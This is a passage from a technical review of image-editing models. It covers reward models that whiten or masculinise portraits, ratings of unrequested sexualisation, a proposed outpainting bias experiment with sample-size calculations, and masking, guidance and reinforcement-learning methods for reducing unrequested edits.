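### Reward models that turn people White

The same method also changed people's apparent race. Abdel Magid and colleagues tested this with prompts that named only an occupation, such as "photo of a doctor". They searched for starting noise that made the generator draw a doctor from a particular group, for example an Asian woman. They then optimised that noise against each reward model and checked which group the person in the resulting image most resembled.

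| Reward model | Non-White subjects who became White |
|---|---|
| HPS | 89.2% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% |
| CLIP | 36.2% |

The large majority of White subjects remained White. More than 39% of female subjects became male under ImageReward, and more than 26% did under CLIP.

The generators rarely drew such varied people by themselves, so the researchers had to search for starting noise that produced them. Any change to that noise might therefore have turned people White by returning the picture to the generator's usual output. A second run makes this explanation less likely. When the researchers changed the noise to lower the score instead, non-White subjects mostly kept their apparent race, and under HPS and ImageReward more of the others became Black.

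HPS and ImageReward also gave White faces the highest average rank in matched sets of pictures, even when the prompt used a negative word such as "dishonest". This supports the idea that the scores themselves favour White faces. The exact percentages are less certain, because the software that classified race relied on CLIP, and HPS is a version of CLIP. Optimisation may sometimes have changed how CLIP encodes a face more than how the face looks to a person.

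Given these results, developers could check whether reward models caused the lightened skin and race changes in the portrait audits. The results don't show that they did, since the audits didn't compare editors before and after reward training.

### Ratings that show little difference between women and men

Human ratings of ordinary text-to-image pictures give a different result. *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examined how beauty is depicted by Stable Diffusion 3.5 and F-Lite, a model its developers trained only on pictures marked as safe for work. The prompts described men, women and non-binary people with positive, negative or neutral traits, such as "bright eyes", "frizzy hair" or "narrow lips".

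Sixty women and non-binary people in the UK rated 1,200 of the pictures, with three raters per picture. One rating was for nudity or sexualisation, on a scale from 1 (safe for work) to 6 (not safe for work). About 22% of these ratings fell in the upper half of the scale, although the prompts were not designed to get around the models' safety training. This supports the claim that image models produce unrequested sexual content.

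Dinkar and colleagues report that women from neutral prompts received significantly lower ratings than several other groups, including women from negative prompts and men from positive ones. The groups in these comparisons differ in the kind of prompt, and some also differ in gender, so comparing women and men within each kind of prompt shows the effect of gender more clearly.

| Prompt | Difference between women's and men's ratings | p-value |
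|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.05 points | 1.000 |
| Negative | 0.02 points | 1.000 |
| Positive | 0.43 points | 0.033 |

Women and men received practically the same ratings with neutral and negative prompts. The paper reports that men received higher ratings with positive prompts, but its table can't confirm this because it doesn't state which group's ratings were subtracted from the other's. With neutral prompts, non-binary people received ratings about 0.4 points higher than either women or men.

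The study can't rule out a small gap, because the smallest difference that reached significance on this question was about 0.38 points. An average can also hide a difference in extremes, since a few explicit pictures of women could balance a larger number of pictures of bare-chested men.

Although both experiments used versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5, these findings are compatible with the large gap in bare shoulders, because a rater might reasonably give a woman in a sleeveless top a 1 for sexual content. They are also compatible with the PickScore result, because Dinkar and colleagues didn't optimise pictures against a reward model. They are evidence against the idea that every image model sexualises women more than men whatever the prompt.

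### The missing experiment

An experiment on outpainting would take matched photographs of women and men, keep the person, and generate what lies beyond the border. *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough* (2024) is a precedent, though it used inpainting to replace people in existing photographs instead. It generated 30 versions for each group, such as women and men, with the same guidance settings, to reduce bias in image datasets.

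The researchers could photograph consenting women and men from head to knees, in the same grey T-shirt, trousers and pose, against the same wall and in the same light. They would then crop each photograph in two ways, once at the neck and once lower down, to include the shoulders and part of the shirt. The full photographs would show what each person was wearing. The tool would extend both crops downwards with an empty prompt.

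The tight crop would show what clothes the tool invents when the photograph gives almost no evidence of them, and the wider crop would show whether visible clothing corrects the result. If the gap appears only in the tight crop, the tool has a skewed prior but uses the evidence in the photograph. A gap in the wider crop would be more worrying, because the tool would be adding revealing clothes even though the photograph shows an ordinary T-shirt.

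The same T-shirt fits different bodies differently. To control for this, the researchers could combine one photograph of a clothed torso with the heads of different women and men, so that every pixel of clothing stays the same. The joins would have to look natural, since an editor might respond unexpectedly to an obvious composite.

Researchers would need to set the scoring rules in advance. A checklist could record underwear, swimwear, a bare midriff, a bare chest and a neckline below a fixed point, with the same rules for everyone. Researchers should report each item separately, because people judge a bare chest differently on a man and a woman. Measuring how much skin is exposed would add a check that doesn't depend on anyone's sense of what is sexual.

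In commercial tools, a safety filter may block a revealing picture before the user sees it. Researchers would miss these blocked outputs if they retried until they got a result, so they should count them separately for women and men. They should also record any prompt text that the product adds.

A gap in this experiment would show that the tool treats matched women and men differently. To show that it exaggerates how people dress, the researchers would also need to know how often women and men wear such clothes in comparable photographs. To find out whether the training pictures caused the gap, they could retrain an open model on a more balanced set and run the test again.

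### How many pictures it would need

If a tool produces sexualised fills for 10% of pictures of women and 2% of pictures of men, a small test could easily miss the difference. A test with 20 pictures of each would produce, on average, two sexualised fills of women and fewer than one of men.

Researchers usually choose a sample large enough to give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. For two rates p₁ and p₂ with average p̄, a standard formula gives the number of outputs needed in each group:

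n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

With rates of 0.10 and 0.02, the average is 0.06. The two terms in the square brackets are about 0.658 and 0.279, which sum to 0.937. Squaring the sum and dividing by 0.08² gives about 137, so the researchers should plan for roughly 140 outputs per group, though this number would be very different for other rates.

| Rate for women | Rate for men | Outputs needed per group |
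|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | about 20 |
| 10% | 2% | about 140 |
| 10% | 5% | about 435 |
| 2% | 1% | about 2,300 |

The iGPT experiment had 40 outputs per group. With groups of that size, a test would detect a difference between rates of 10% and 2% at most about a third of the time, so the experiment could detect a gap only because the gap was so large.

The formula assumes that outputs are independent, which isn't true if the researchers extend the same face many times. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of outputs per face and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If ρ is 0.3, using ten outputs per face raises the number of outputs needed from 140 to about 520 per group, which takes 52 people. If each face is used only once, 140 people per group are enough.

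The same correction applies to the iGPT result. With eight completions per face and the same ρ of 0.3, the 40 completions for each gender are equivalent to only about 13 independent ones. The observed rates would then correspond to roughly 7 revealing completions in 13 for women and 1 in 13 for men. A difference at least that large would still arise by chance only about 3% of the time.

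## Tests of constraints applied without retraining

A developer can reduce unrequested changes without altering an editor's weights, either by controlling how the editor runs or by processing the picture afterwards. (VAE-LFA and FreqEdit, the corrections for repeated edits, also work this way.) Someone who runs an open model such as Qwen-Image-Edit can intervene at any denoising step, but a customer of a commercial service controls only the request and what happens to the returned picture.

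### Blending the source back in

If an editor redraws the forehead along with the jaw, software can keep putting the original forehead back while the editor works. This is called latent blending. At a given step, let z be the half-finished latent, z_src the latent of the source, n the starting noise, and σ the share of noise remaining, which falls from 1 to 0. The mask M is 1 where the edit may change the picture and 0 elsewhere. The software computes

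noised source = σ × n + (1 − σ) × z_src

new z = M × z + (1 − M) × noised source

The first line makes the source as noisy as the rest of the latent, because the network was trained with the same amount of noise everywhere. The second keeps the edit inside the mask and replaces everything outside it with the noised source.

He and colleagues blend only at steps 5, 10 and 15 of 28. Most of the benefit came from the first blend. When the task was to add an object, a single blend at step 5 raised their score for consistency outside the target from 89.5 to 93.6, and all three blends raised it to 94.5. Early steps mostly settle the layout, so an early correction can stop an editor from moving things around. Adding a fourth blend at step 20 slightly lowered the ratings for naturalness. He and colleagues explain that source pixels frozen so late don't merge well with the new content beside them.

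This kind of blending doesn't guarantee that the pixels in the protected area stay identical. The editor can alter that area again during the roughly dozen steps after the last blend, and the autoencoder then decodes the whole latent.

### Finding the region from the instruction

Blending needs a mask, which He and colleagues obtain from the editor's own attention. Their software measures how strongly each patch of the picture responds to the relevant words of the instruction and marks the patches above a threshold. This first mask is rough; for a request to remove a brick house, it covered only the most prominent part of the building. The software therefore averages the network's internal features separately over the marked and unmarked patches, then assigns every patch to the group whose average it resembles more.

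The software chooses which tokens to use for the mask based on the edit. It uses source tokens to remove an object and target tokens to add one, since an added object appears only in the target image as it forms. For a replacement, it combines the regions from both. It then keeps only the largest connected region, fills small holes and widens the edge slightly. Keeping one region removes stray specks, but if a user asks for glasses on two people, the mask could leave one of them out.

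He and colleagues tested the method on 572 real images. The table also includes GRAG, a method that adjusts attention instead of overwriting latents. Content consistency measures how well objects and background outside the target match the source.

| Editor | Instruction following | Content consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 70.8 | 90.1 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit with GRAG | 67.3 | 93.3 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit with localisation and blending | 71.2 | 94.4 |
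| Step1X-Edit | 59.1 | 94.0 |
| Step1X-Edit with GRAG | 59.6 | 94.6 |
| Step1X-Edit with localisation and blending | 60.8 | 94.8 |

If a perfect copy scores 100 for consistency, the method closed about two fifths of the gap to that score on Qwen-Image-Edit but only an eighth on Step1X-Edit, which had less to correct. Instruction following on Qwen-Image-Edit hardly changed: the difference was 0.35 points, or about two edits in 572. GRAG's instruction following on that model fell by the equivalent of about 20 edits, so some of its gain in consistency may come from editing less.

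### Varying the guidance across the picture

InstructPix2Pix applies its two guidance strengths, for the text and the source, to the whole picture. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Scoped Guidance*, let both strengths vary from place to place. Their software adds up each patch's attention to the instruction over the first ten steps and converts the total into a map M, which runs from about 0 to about 1. The strengths at each point are then

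text strength = 7.5 × M

source strength = 1.5 + 1.5 × M

The instruction keeps its full strength where attention is high, and the pull towards the source doubles there. It has almost no effect where attention is low. If the attention map is too flat to single out a region, the software uses the ordinary settings.

Setting M to 0 in the guidance formula leaves 1.5 × e(x, ∅) − 0.5 × e(∅, ∅), which is the model's prediction from the source image with no instruction. The method therefore removes the instruction's influence on the background, but not that of the learned prior. A model that tends to smooth skin regardless of the request can still do so.

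Li and colleagues applied the method to a version of InstructPix2Pix fine-tuned on the MagicBrush dataset. Over 700 test pictures, average background PSNR rose from 81.4 to 82.2 dB. These averages understate the improvement because 529 of the pictures had no background to protect and automatically scored 100 dB. For the other 171, the figures imply a rise from about 23.8 to 27.0 dB. The outputs matched the requested description about as well as before.

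In a control experiment, Li and colleagues replaced each map with its own average, so that every part of a picture got the same moderate guidance. This preserved the background just as well, but the edits matched their descriptions less closely. The result suggests that weaker guidance protected the background, and that the map helped by keeping the edit strong at the target.

A stronger pull towards the source can also obstruct the edit. When Li and colleagues raised the maximum strength from 3 to 4.5, three more outputs went badly wrong, all from requests to remove something. *Refinement Is Inherently Editable* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in mask blending and attention control, which often weaken the edit to keep the background faithful. Li and colleagues left newer editors to future work, so their results may not carry over to Qwen-Image-Edit or FLUX.

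### Using the editor's own output to find the region

To find the region to edit, Wang and colleagues' SR-Edit runs the editor for a few quick steps and subtracts the source image from the provisional result, pixel by pixel. An automatic threshold separates large differences from small ones. The software then removes specks, closes gaps, discards any region smaller than 1,000 pixels (roughly a 32-by-32 square), and uses what remains as the edit region.

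Instead of overwriting the rest, SR-Edit pulls it towards the source. At each correction step, the editor's predicted movement becomes

predicted movement − k × (predicted finished picture − source), applied outside the region only

Here k sets the strength of the correction and grows as denoising proceeds. The correction is the practical form of the conditioning factor from the theory of learned priors, and it is zero if the prediction already matches the source. The cycle runs twice, so the second estimate of the region comes from a better picture than the first.

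Wang and colleagues measured preservation on 578 edits, using hand-marked regions. A lower LPIPS means better preservation. The last column measures how well the edited region matches its description.

| Editor | SSIM outside the region | LPIPS outside the region | Match inside the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructPix2Pix | 0.76 | 0.156 | 25.9 |
| InstructPix2Pix with SR-Edit | 0.86 | 0.105 | 26.0 |
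| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | 0.87 | 0.082 | 27.0 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 with SR-Edit | 0.94 | 0.047 | 26.9 |

The edits stayed about as strong with SR-Edit, so the improvement didn't come from producing near-copies of the original images. SR-Edit did make editing slower, raising the average time for an edit with Qwen-Image-Edit from 54 to 75 seconds. It also scored below a rival method, SpotEdit, on a second benchmark, where a vision-language judge gave Step1X-Edit 4.00 by itself, 4.01 with SR-Edit and 4.08 with SpotEdit.

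A poor estimate of the region can give worse results than no estimate. When Wang and colleagues ran only one cycle on Qwen-Image-Edit, the judge's score was 3.60, compared with 3.84 for the unmodified editor. With two cycles it was 3.94. The full method still sometimes protects too much. When the instruction was to replace a wooden cabin with a tent, it produced a hybrid of the two.

SR-Edit also has a limitation, because it treats any large, coherent change as part of the edit. This works well against the faint, scattered changes that Wang and colleagues found outside the target. But if an editor moves an elephant that the instruction didn't mention, SR-Edit will probably include the elephant in the edit region. A method that starts from the words of the instruction has a better chance of protecting it. *SAM-Flow* (Cui, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines both sources of evidence, using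 a trial picture and attention maps tied to particular words.

### Pasting the edit back onto the photograph

None of these methods works through a commercial API, which does not expose the model's latents or attention. Ilyosbekov tested what a customer can do instead, using previews of cosmetic surgery. The study covered five editors from four companies: two versions of OpenAI's GPT Image 2.6 (Sunburst and the faster Flare), Google's Nano Banana 2.1, ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Pro and Black Forest Labs' FLUX 3.

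Ilyosbekov used GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst to make two versions of each of eight computer-generated people, one with a looser jaw and neck and one with a nose that a patient might want reshaped. Each editor then had to tighten the jaw and neck in the first version or reshape the nose in the second.

In the prompt-only condition, the editor's output was the final result. In the other condition, software aligned the output with the original photograph and pasted only the requested region into it, blending the edges. Testing 16 faces with five editors under both conditions took 160 attempts, and two more attempts applied both procedures to one face in succession, for a total of 162. The identity-comparison software found no face in one nose picture, which ruled out ten attempts, or in one other output. That left 151 scored outputs.

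The main measure is the localisation ratio:

localisation ratio = target change ÷ (target change + off-target change)

Target change is the average colour difference between source and output inside the requested region. Off-target change is the same average over the forehead, brows and eyes, which should not change. A ratio of 0.5 means both areas changed equally per pixel, and 1 means only the target changed.

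| Measure (median) | Prompt only | Edit pasted back |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation ratio | 0.682 | 0.989 |
| Target change | 6.6 | 6.1 |
| Off-target change | 3.14 | 0.04 |

For the same face and editor, pasting raised the ratio by a median of 0.315, with a 95% interval of 0.279 to 0.366.

The method partly guarantees the ratio of 0.989. The software copies the forehead from the original photograph, so the off-target change is close to zero whatever the editor did. If an editor returned a stranger's face and the target change was 30, the ratio after pasting would be 30 ÷ 30.04, or 0.999. The ratio confirms that the software worked, as Ilyosbekov acknowledges, but doesn't show that the edit was good.

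The target change is more informative, because pasting could have discarded much of the requested edit and apparently didn't. Even this comparison is approximate, because each condition used a newly generated picture and results vary between runs. For the jaw edit, FLUX 3's target change was 0.9 without pasting and 2.3 with it, although pasting shouldn't strengthen an edit.

### Warnings in the prompt

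The prompt-only results also show how well written warnings work. Every request included instructions to avoid beauty filters, skin smoothing, airbrushing and wrinkle removal, to keep the same person with natural skin texture, and to change only facial tissue and contour. The zone around the forehead and eyes still changed by 3.14, nearly half as much as the target zone.

The warnings probably didn't prevent smoothing because they are only more text for the editor to condition on, which can make smooth skin less likely but can't rule it out. The feature descriptions that Seo and colleagues added to their portrait requests have the same limit. The smoothing might have been worse without the warnings, but Ilyosbekov included them in every request, so the study can't show how much they helped.

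The prompt-only results also differ a good deal between editors.

| Editor | Jaw edit: ratio | Jaw edit: target change | Nose edit: ratio | Nose edit: target change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX 3 | 1.000 | 0.9 | 0.991 | 7.3 |
| GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst | 0.617 | 6.8 | 0.734 | 8.5 |
| GPT Image 2.6 Flare | 0.606 | 6.3 | 0.734 | 8.2 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 0.604 | 5.0 | 0.733 | 8.4 |
| Nano Banana 2.1 | 0.537 | 3.8 | 0.673 | 6.9 |

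FLUX 3 got a perfect score on the jaw edit by producing near-copies, in which a tiny change to the jaw made up nearly all the difference. Its score on the nose edit is a real success, because it changed the nose about as much as the other editors did while leaving the upper face almost the same. These two cases can't be distinguished by the ratio alone.

Nano Banana 2.1 had the lowest ratio for the jaw edit, with the upper face changing almost as much per pixel as the jaw. The scores for nose edits may be too high for every editor, because the protected zone excludes the mouth and jaw. An editor that reshaped the nose and also slimmed the jaw would score no lower for the jaw change.

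The study was small, with one output per condition and no ratings from surgeons or anyone else. GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst also prepared the source pictures, which could have affected its results. Still, four of the five editors changed the upper face substantially in both tasks despite explicit warnings. This is good evidence that such warnings aren't enough to prevent unrequested changes.

### What vendors offer

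OpenAI's *Generate images with high input fidelity* (2025) introduced input_fidelity, a parameter for preserving the input image, and recommended the value "high" for pictures with faces or logos. When a developer asked on the company's forum whether masks would now be stricter, OpenAI replied that masking had not changed. The parameter is still available on gpt-image-1.5, where it defaults to "low", according to OpenAI's reference page.

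Newer models no longer let developers choose the input fidelity. OpenAI's September 2026 documentation says that gpt-image-2 automatically processes every input picture at high fidelity, and the guide to GPT Image 2.6 tells developers to leave the parameter out. Processing the input at high fidelity doesn't guarantee a faithful output, as the smoothed foreheads from GPT Image 2.6 show.

The "complexity" setting in GPT Image 2.6, which controls how much the model plans before it draws, may now matter more. OpenAI warns that higher complexity can "introduce unwanted changes", yet the default is high. Its prompting guide suggests starting with low when only one detail should change. Ilyosbekov doesn't report the level used in the surgery tests, so a lower one might have reduced the smoothing. Repeating those tests at all three levels would be an easy way to find out.

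Google's *Nano Banana image generation* describes a similar control over how much the model reasons before it generates an image. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, the default level is minimal, and developers can't turn reasoning off. It is unclear whether less reasoning leads to fewer unrequested changes in Google's editors.

OpenAI also lets users mark what they want to change. Developers can send a transparent overlay with, for example, a circle around a vase, but they can't combine it with a mask. ChatGPT users can place comments on the picture, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT Images 2.5 in the API and ChatGPT* advertises as a way "to change only what you want". Overlays and comments identify the target, but they don't prevent changes to other pixels, so OpenAI's advice to paste the edit back still applies.

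### Where masks fail

Pasting creates a seam wherever the two pictures don't match. Lai, Wang and Min (2026) note in *FusionEdit* that hard boundaries cause visible artefacts and make the edit itself harder, so they blend gradually across the edge. But a pixel that is 30% edit and 70% original still shows most of the original, so when an editor narrowed a jaw in the surgery tests, the old outline sometimes remained faintly visible.

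A change of pose or viewpoint is harder to repair. Ilyosbekov's software can shift, rotate and rescale the output, but it can't turn a head back. In early tests on profile views, it pasted a translucent nose onto the cheek. It now skips the pasting when the head is turned too far and returns the editor's full output, so those pictures have no protection. Ilyosbekov and colleagues saw a similar problem with latent blending when Qwen-Image-Edit changed the viewpoint. Restoring parts of the old layout made the result look like two photographs stitched together.

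Shadows and reflections cause errors even when the mask outlines the object perfectly. If a user removes a lamp, restoring everything outside its outline also restores its glow on the wall. Widening the mask to include the glow lets the editor remove it, but also redraw a large part of the wall.

*DirectEdit* (2026), another blending method, treats the whole picture as editable when the request is for a new style, so the mask protects nothing.

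A mask also doesn't protect the area inside it. In the surgery tests, the median identity score was 0.803 for prompt-only outputs and 0.820 after pasting back the original photograph outside the mask, so this step barely made the person more recognisable. Some of the remaining loss of likeness comes from the requested surgery, but the score doesn't distinguish a reshaped nose from other changes in the same area.

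This limit matters most for outpainting, where the mask already protects the whole original photograph. In Crikey's test, Photoshop added briefs to a headshot, and the result could still get a perfect score for preservation. A mask can't prevent a sexualised fill, however tightly it is drawn, because the tool has to put something in the blank area.

Content filters apply to what a model invents. OpenAI's API checks generated pictures separately from any mask and can block one as sexual. But such a filter compares the picture with a content policy, not with the source photograph. It might stop nudity, but it could allow a bikini that a model adds below a professional headshot, since the same bikini would be acceptable in a holiday picture.

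## Training experiments that penalise unrequested changes

Unlike masks and filters, retraining can change an editor's learned prior. But ordinary training also causes some unrequested changes, because the example edits often contain changes that their instructions don't mention.

### What a flawed pair teaches

Each training example for a supervised editor has a source picture, an instruction and a finished edit. Making millions of these by hand would cost too much, so researchers generate them. *Instruct-CLIP* (Chen, Sra and Sen, 2025) describes how InstructPix2Pix's data was made. An image model drew two pictures from two slightly different captions, reusing its attention maps for the words the captions shared so that the layouts would match. A language model wrote the instruction from the captions alone, so the instruction left out any other differences between the pictures, such as a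 changed wall.

Suppose 1,000 pairs carry the instruction "add glasses", and in 300 of them the second face also has smoother skin. Let 0 stand for the original skin and 1 for smoothed skin. While the picture is still pure noise, the editor can't tell which kind of pair it has been given, so its best prediction p is the one that minimises the average squared error

0.7 × p² + 0.3 × (1 − p)²

The answer is p = 0.3. As the picture takes shape, the predictions settle on one version or the other, and a perfectly trained editor smooths the skin in 30% of its outputs. An editor that always kept the freckles would have a higher training error, because the formula treats both the glasses and the smoothing as parts of a picture to reproduce.

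In InstructPix2Pix's data, both pictures in each pair came from the same image model, so stray differences probably ran in both directions, with skin sometimes smoother and sometimes rougher in the edited picture. Some newer datasets pair a real photograph with the output of an existing editor, so a model trained on them also learns that editor's habits, such as beautifying faces. *Overpainting* (2026) made 22,822 such pairs by running FLUX.1 Kontext on 11,323 photographs, but only 43.8% survived filtering. About 6.4% of the results were nearly identical to the source, while others restyled the whole picture or ignored the source altogether.

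Using two video frames as a before-and-after training example avoids generated pictures, but *Learning Action and Reasoning-Centric Image Editing from Videos and Simulations* (2024) notes that the frames sometimes differ in more ways than the text describes. Inpainting only the named object confines the change to one region, but can't produce examples of global edits such as a new style.

### Correcting the data

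The simplest remedy is to remove bad image pairs from the training data. *Visual Autoregressive Modeling for Instruction-Guided Image Editing* (2025) used a vision-language model to check whether the differences between the images in each pair matched the instruction "precisely without additional elements", and whether both images were clear. The researchers discarded about a million pairs and trained on 3.92 million.

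In *SuperEdit*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) kept the training pictures and rewrote the instructions. They showed GPT-4o the original and edited pictures, asked it to describe the differences in layout, objects, fine detail and style, and had it shorten the answer to fit the editor's 77-token limit. If the edited face has glasses and smoother skin, the new instruction should mention both. The editor then learns to smooth skin when an instruction asks for it, and should be less likely to do so otherwise.

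Li and colleagues trained an editor with InstructPix2Pix's design on 40,000 pairs from three datasets, and GPT-4o judged whether its outputs preserved what the instruction didn't concern. With InstructPix2Pix's original data, 53% passed, compared with 75% with the corrected set. The share that followed the instruction also rose, from 41% to 62%, so near-copies of the input image can't explain the gain. Li and colleagues then added deliberately wrong instructions, such as "two cats" for a picture with one new cat, and penalised the editor unless the right instruction gave a better prediction than the wrong one by a set margin. This raised preservation only to 77%. Fifteen people rated the finished editor 3.86 out of 5 for preservation, compared with 2.62 for InstructPix2Pix.

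The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewriting, because the two training sets contain different pictures. About a fifth of the new set came from MagicBrush, whose pairs people had already checked and whose instructions Li and colleagues did not rewrite. An older editor trained with MagicBrush scored 70% for preservation on the same benchmark without any rewriting. Training on the same 40,000 pairs with their original instructions would show how much the new wording adds. Rewriting also can't correct for differences that GPT-4o misses or can't fit into the instruction, which probably include subtle changes to a face.

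### Learning from scores

Supervised training is limited by the quality of the finished pictures the editor learns to imitate. *Learning an Image Editing Model without Image Editing Pairs* (2025) trains an editor without such pictures. The editor attempts an edit, and a vision-language model answers whether the edit happened and whether the result is still consistent with the source. The training error is calculated from these answers.

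Reinforcement learning needs only a score. For each source and instruction, the editor produces a group of outputs, often 12 or 16, from different random noise, and a reward model scores them. In the most common version, the software subtracts the group's average score and divides by the standard deviation. The result is called the advantage, which is positive for outputs better than their group's average. Training then makes the denoising steps behind those outputs more likely and the steps behind the others less likely, with a limit on how far one update can go. (Self-distillation for repeated edits also trains an editor on its own outputs, but without a score.)

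Training on a score for the whole picture can make over-editing worse. In *CoCoEdit*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested Edit-R1, a training method whose reward comes from a vision-language model. It raised FLUX.1 Kontext's editing score but lowered PSNR outside the target area by about 5 dB. Xu and colleagues found that Edit-R1 reduced the share of nearly unchanged protected pixels from 57.6% to 52.0%.

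Part of the reason may be that these judges are worse at assessing preservation than edits. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EditScore*, measured how often models preferred the same output as human experts. GPT-5 agreed with the experts on 78% of pairs for instruction following and 67% for consistency. The open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B agreed on only 54% and 44%. (A tie counted as a wrong answer, which may be how it fell below 50%.)

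### Rewarding unchanged pixels

CoCoEdit adds a pixel comparison to the vision-language model's score. Wu and colleagues assembled 40,000 source pictures with instructions for local edits and a mask of each target. The software compares each output with its source outside the mask, using peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) and structural similarity (SSIM), then puts both measures on a scale from 0 to 1 and averages them. The reward is a weighted sum of this average and the model's score, converted to a value between 0 and 1.

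One number per picture doesn't tell the editor where it went wrong, so the training error includes two more terms:

r × max(0, d_out − τ₁)

(1 − r) × max(0, τ₂ − d_in)

Here d_out is the distance between the prediction and the source outside the mask, d_in is the distance inside it, and τ₁ and τ₂ are thresholds. The first term has most weight for good outputs and penalises changes outside the mask beyond a small tolerance. Wu and colleagues intend the second term for poor outputs, which often fail by editing too little. It should penalise a target that still looks like the source.

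Taken literally, the second formula does the opposite. CoCoEdit learns from poor outputs through a mirrored prediction, which moves in the reverse direction to the editor's real prediction, and d_in measures the mirrored one. Suppose the source value is 0 and the old prediction is 5. Pushing the mirrored prediction out to 6 pulls the real one back to 4, closer to the source. Either the printed formula or the explanation seems to contain a mistake. The main ablation tested both terms together, so it doesn't show which.

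The method as a whole improved both editors in the tests. For the editing score, a vision-language model rated results from 0 to 10 on GEdit-Bench, a standard set of edit requests. The last column shows how people ranked the versions of each editor, with 1 as the best.

| Editor | Editing score | PSNR outside the target | LPIPS | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 6.29 | 24.2 dB | 0.150 | 2.1 |
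| FLUX.1 Kontext with Edit-R1 | 7.11 | 19.0 dB | 0.214 | 2.6 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext with CoCoEdit | 6.94 | 25.3 dB | 0.139 | 1.6 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 7.56 | 19.5 dB | 0.185 | 2.7 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit with Edit-R1 | 7.75 | 18.4 dB | 0.214 | 3.3 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit with CoCoEdit | 7.75 | 22.3 dB | 0.162 | 1.4 |

A higher PSNR is weak evidence by itself, since the training rewarded it. But LPIPS, which was not part of the reward, also improved, and people preferred the results. For Qwen-Image-Edit, the gain of 2.8 dB means that the squared error outside the target fell by roughly half.

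When Wu and colleagues weighted the two rewards equally, PSNR rose quickly and the editor ended up making no edits. Weighting the vision-language model's reward at 0.8 and the pixel reward at 0.2 avoided this.

They also trained Qwen-Image-Edit with supervised learning on finished edits for the same 40,000 examples, adding a penalty for changes outside the target. PSNR rose by only 0.8 dB, and the editing score fell to 7.22. They acknowledge that they hadn't selected the finished edits for quality, so the comparison between the two kinds of training isn't quite fair.

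### Separate scores for separate regions

Edit-GRPO, the training method of Xu and colleagues, scores the requested edit separately from the preservation of the rest of the image. With a single overall score, if an output with excellent glasses but a repainted wall scores highly, training makes both more likely. In Edit-GRPO, a vision-language model and CLIP score the edit, while pixel difference, SSIM and LPIPS score the protected region. Each score produces its own advantage. The editing advantage adjusts only the probabilities of picture tokens inside the mask, and the preservation advantage adjusts only those outside it, so the glasses become more likely and the repainted wall less likely.

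Xu and colleagues tested each part on FLUX.1 Kontext, using GEdit-Bench.

| Training | Nearly unchanged pixels outside the target | PSNR outside the target | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 22.4 dB | 6.04 |
| Editing reward only | 52.5% | 21.2 dB | 6.44 |
| Preservation reward only | 64.1% | 24.5 dB | 5.09 |
| Both, combined into one score | 57.9% | 22.8 dB | 6.15 |
| Both, applied to separate regions | 60.3% | 22.9 dB | 6.34 |

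Separating the regions beat the combined score on every measure, though by only 0.1 dB on PSNR. On Qwen-Image-Edit, the full method raised the share of protected pixels left nearly unchanged from 56.7% to 63.0% and the editing score from 7.70 to 7.83. More than a third of the protected pixels still changed noticeably by this measure, though compression in the autoencoder may account for some of these changes.

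Because the mask grows with the edited object, an editor could also raise its preservation reward by making the object bigger.

### Counting faults in words

Neither pixel reward can penalise unrequested smoothing of a cheek if the mask covers the face. ARRO, which Chen and colleagues used to train FLUX.1 Kontext to make minimal changes, needs no mask and bases its reward on lists of faults.

The editor makes 16 candidates for each source and instruction. A vision-language model compares every candidate with the source and writes two lists, one of unimplemented changes and one of unintended changes. A language model then pools the lists from all 16. It removes supposed faults that the instruction requested or implied, splits entries that describe several faults, and merges different descriptions of the same fault. For example, "the wheels became silver" and "the rims changed color" become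 one item. Finally, the vision-language model marks which items on the two pooled lists apply to each candidate. It can't add new items and is prompted to leave doubtful ones unmarked.

Each candidate i gets two rewards. The first, r_i⁽¹⁾, is minus its number of unimplemented changes, and the second, r_i⁽²⁾, is minus its number of unintended changes. The software standardises each reward within the group and combines the results:

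A_i⁽ᵏ⁾ = (r_i⁽ᵏ⁾ − group mean of r⁽ᵏ⁾) ÷ group standard deviation of r⁽ᵏ⁾, for k = 1 and 2

A_i = 0.3 × A_i⁽¹⁾ + 0.7 × A_i⁽²⁾

It then standardises A_i once more across all the groups in the training batch. (A tiny constant added to each standard deviation prevents division by zero.)

Across four invented candidates for "add glasses", the first reward has a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the second has a mean of −1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.12.

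| Candidate | Unimplemented | Unintended | A⁽¹⁾ | A⁽²⁾ | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses, but new skin, hair and background | 0 | 3 | 1.00 | −1.34 | −0.64 |
| Glasses and slightly smoother skin | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Near-copy without glasses | 1 | 0 | −1.00 | 1.34 | 0.64 |
| No glasses, new hair and background | 1 | 2 | −1.00 | −0.45 | −0.61 |

If these four made up the whole batch, the last step would turn the sums into −1.02, 0.98, 1.02 and −0.98. The near-copy gets the highest score by a small margin, so the formula could still reward an editor for doing nothing.

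Standardising each count before combining them reduces the danger that a near-copy will score higher than a good edit. If the software combined the two counts with the same weights and then standardised the total, the near-copy would get 1.24 and the good edit 0.69, because the number of unintended changes varies more than the number of missing ones and would dominate the total.

The choice of training examples also helps. Chen and colleagues dropped every group in which more than half of the candidates fully made the edit, and a successful candidate earns a larger advantage when the others in its group fail. If only the second candidate had added glasses, its A⁽¹⁾ would be 1.73 and its weighted sum 0.83, above the near-copy's 0.77.

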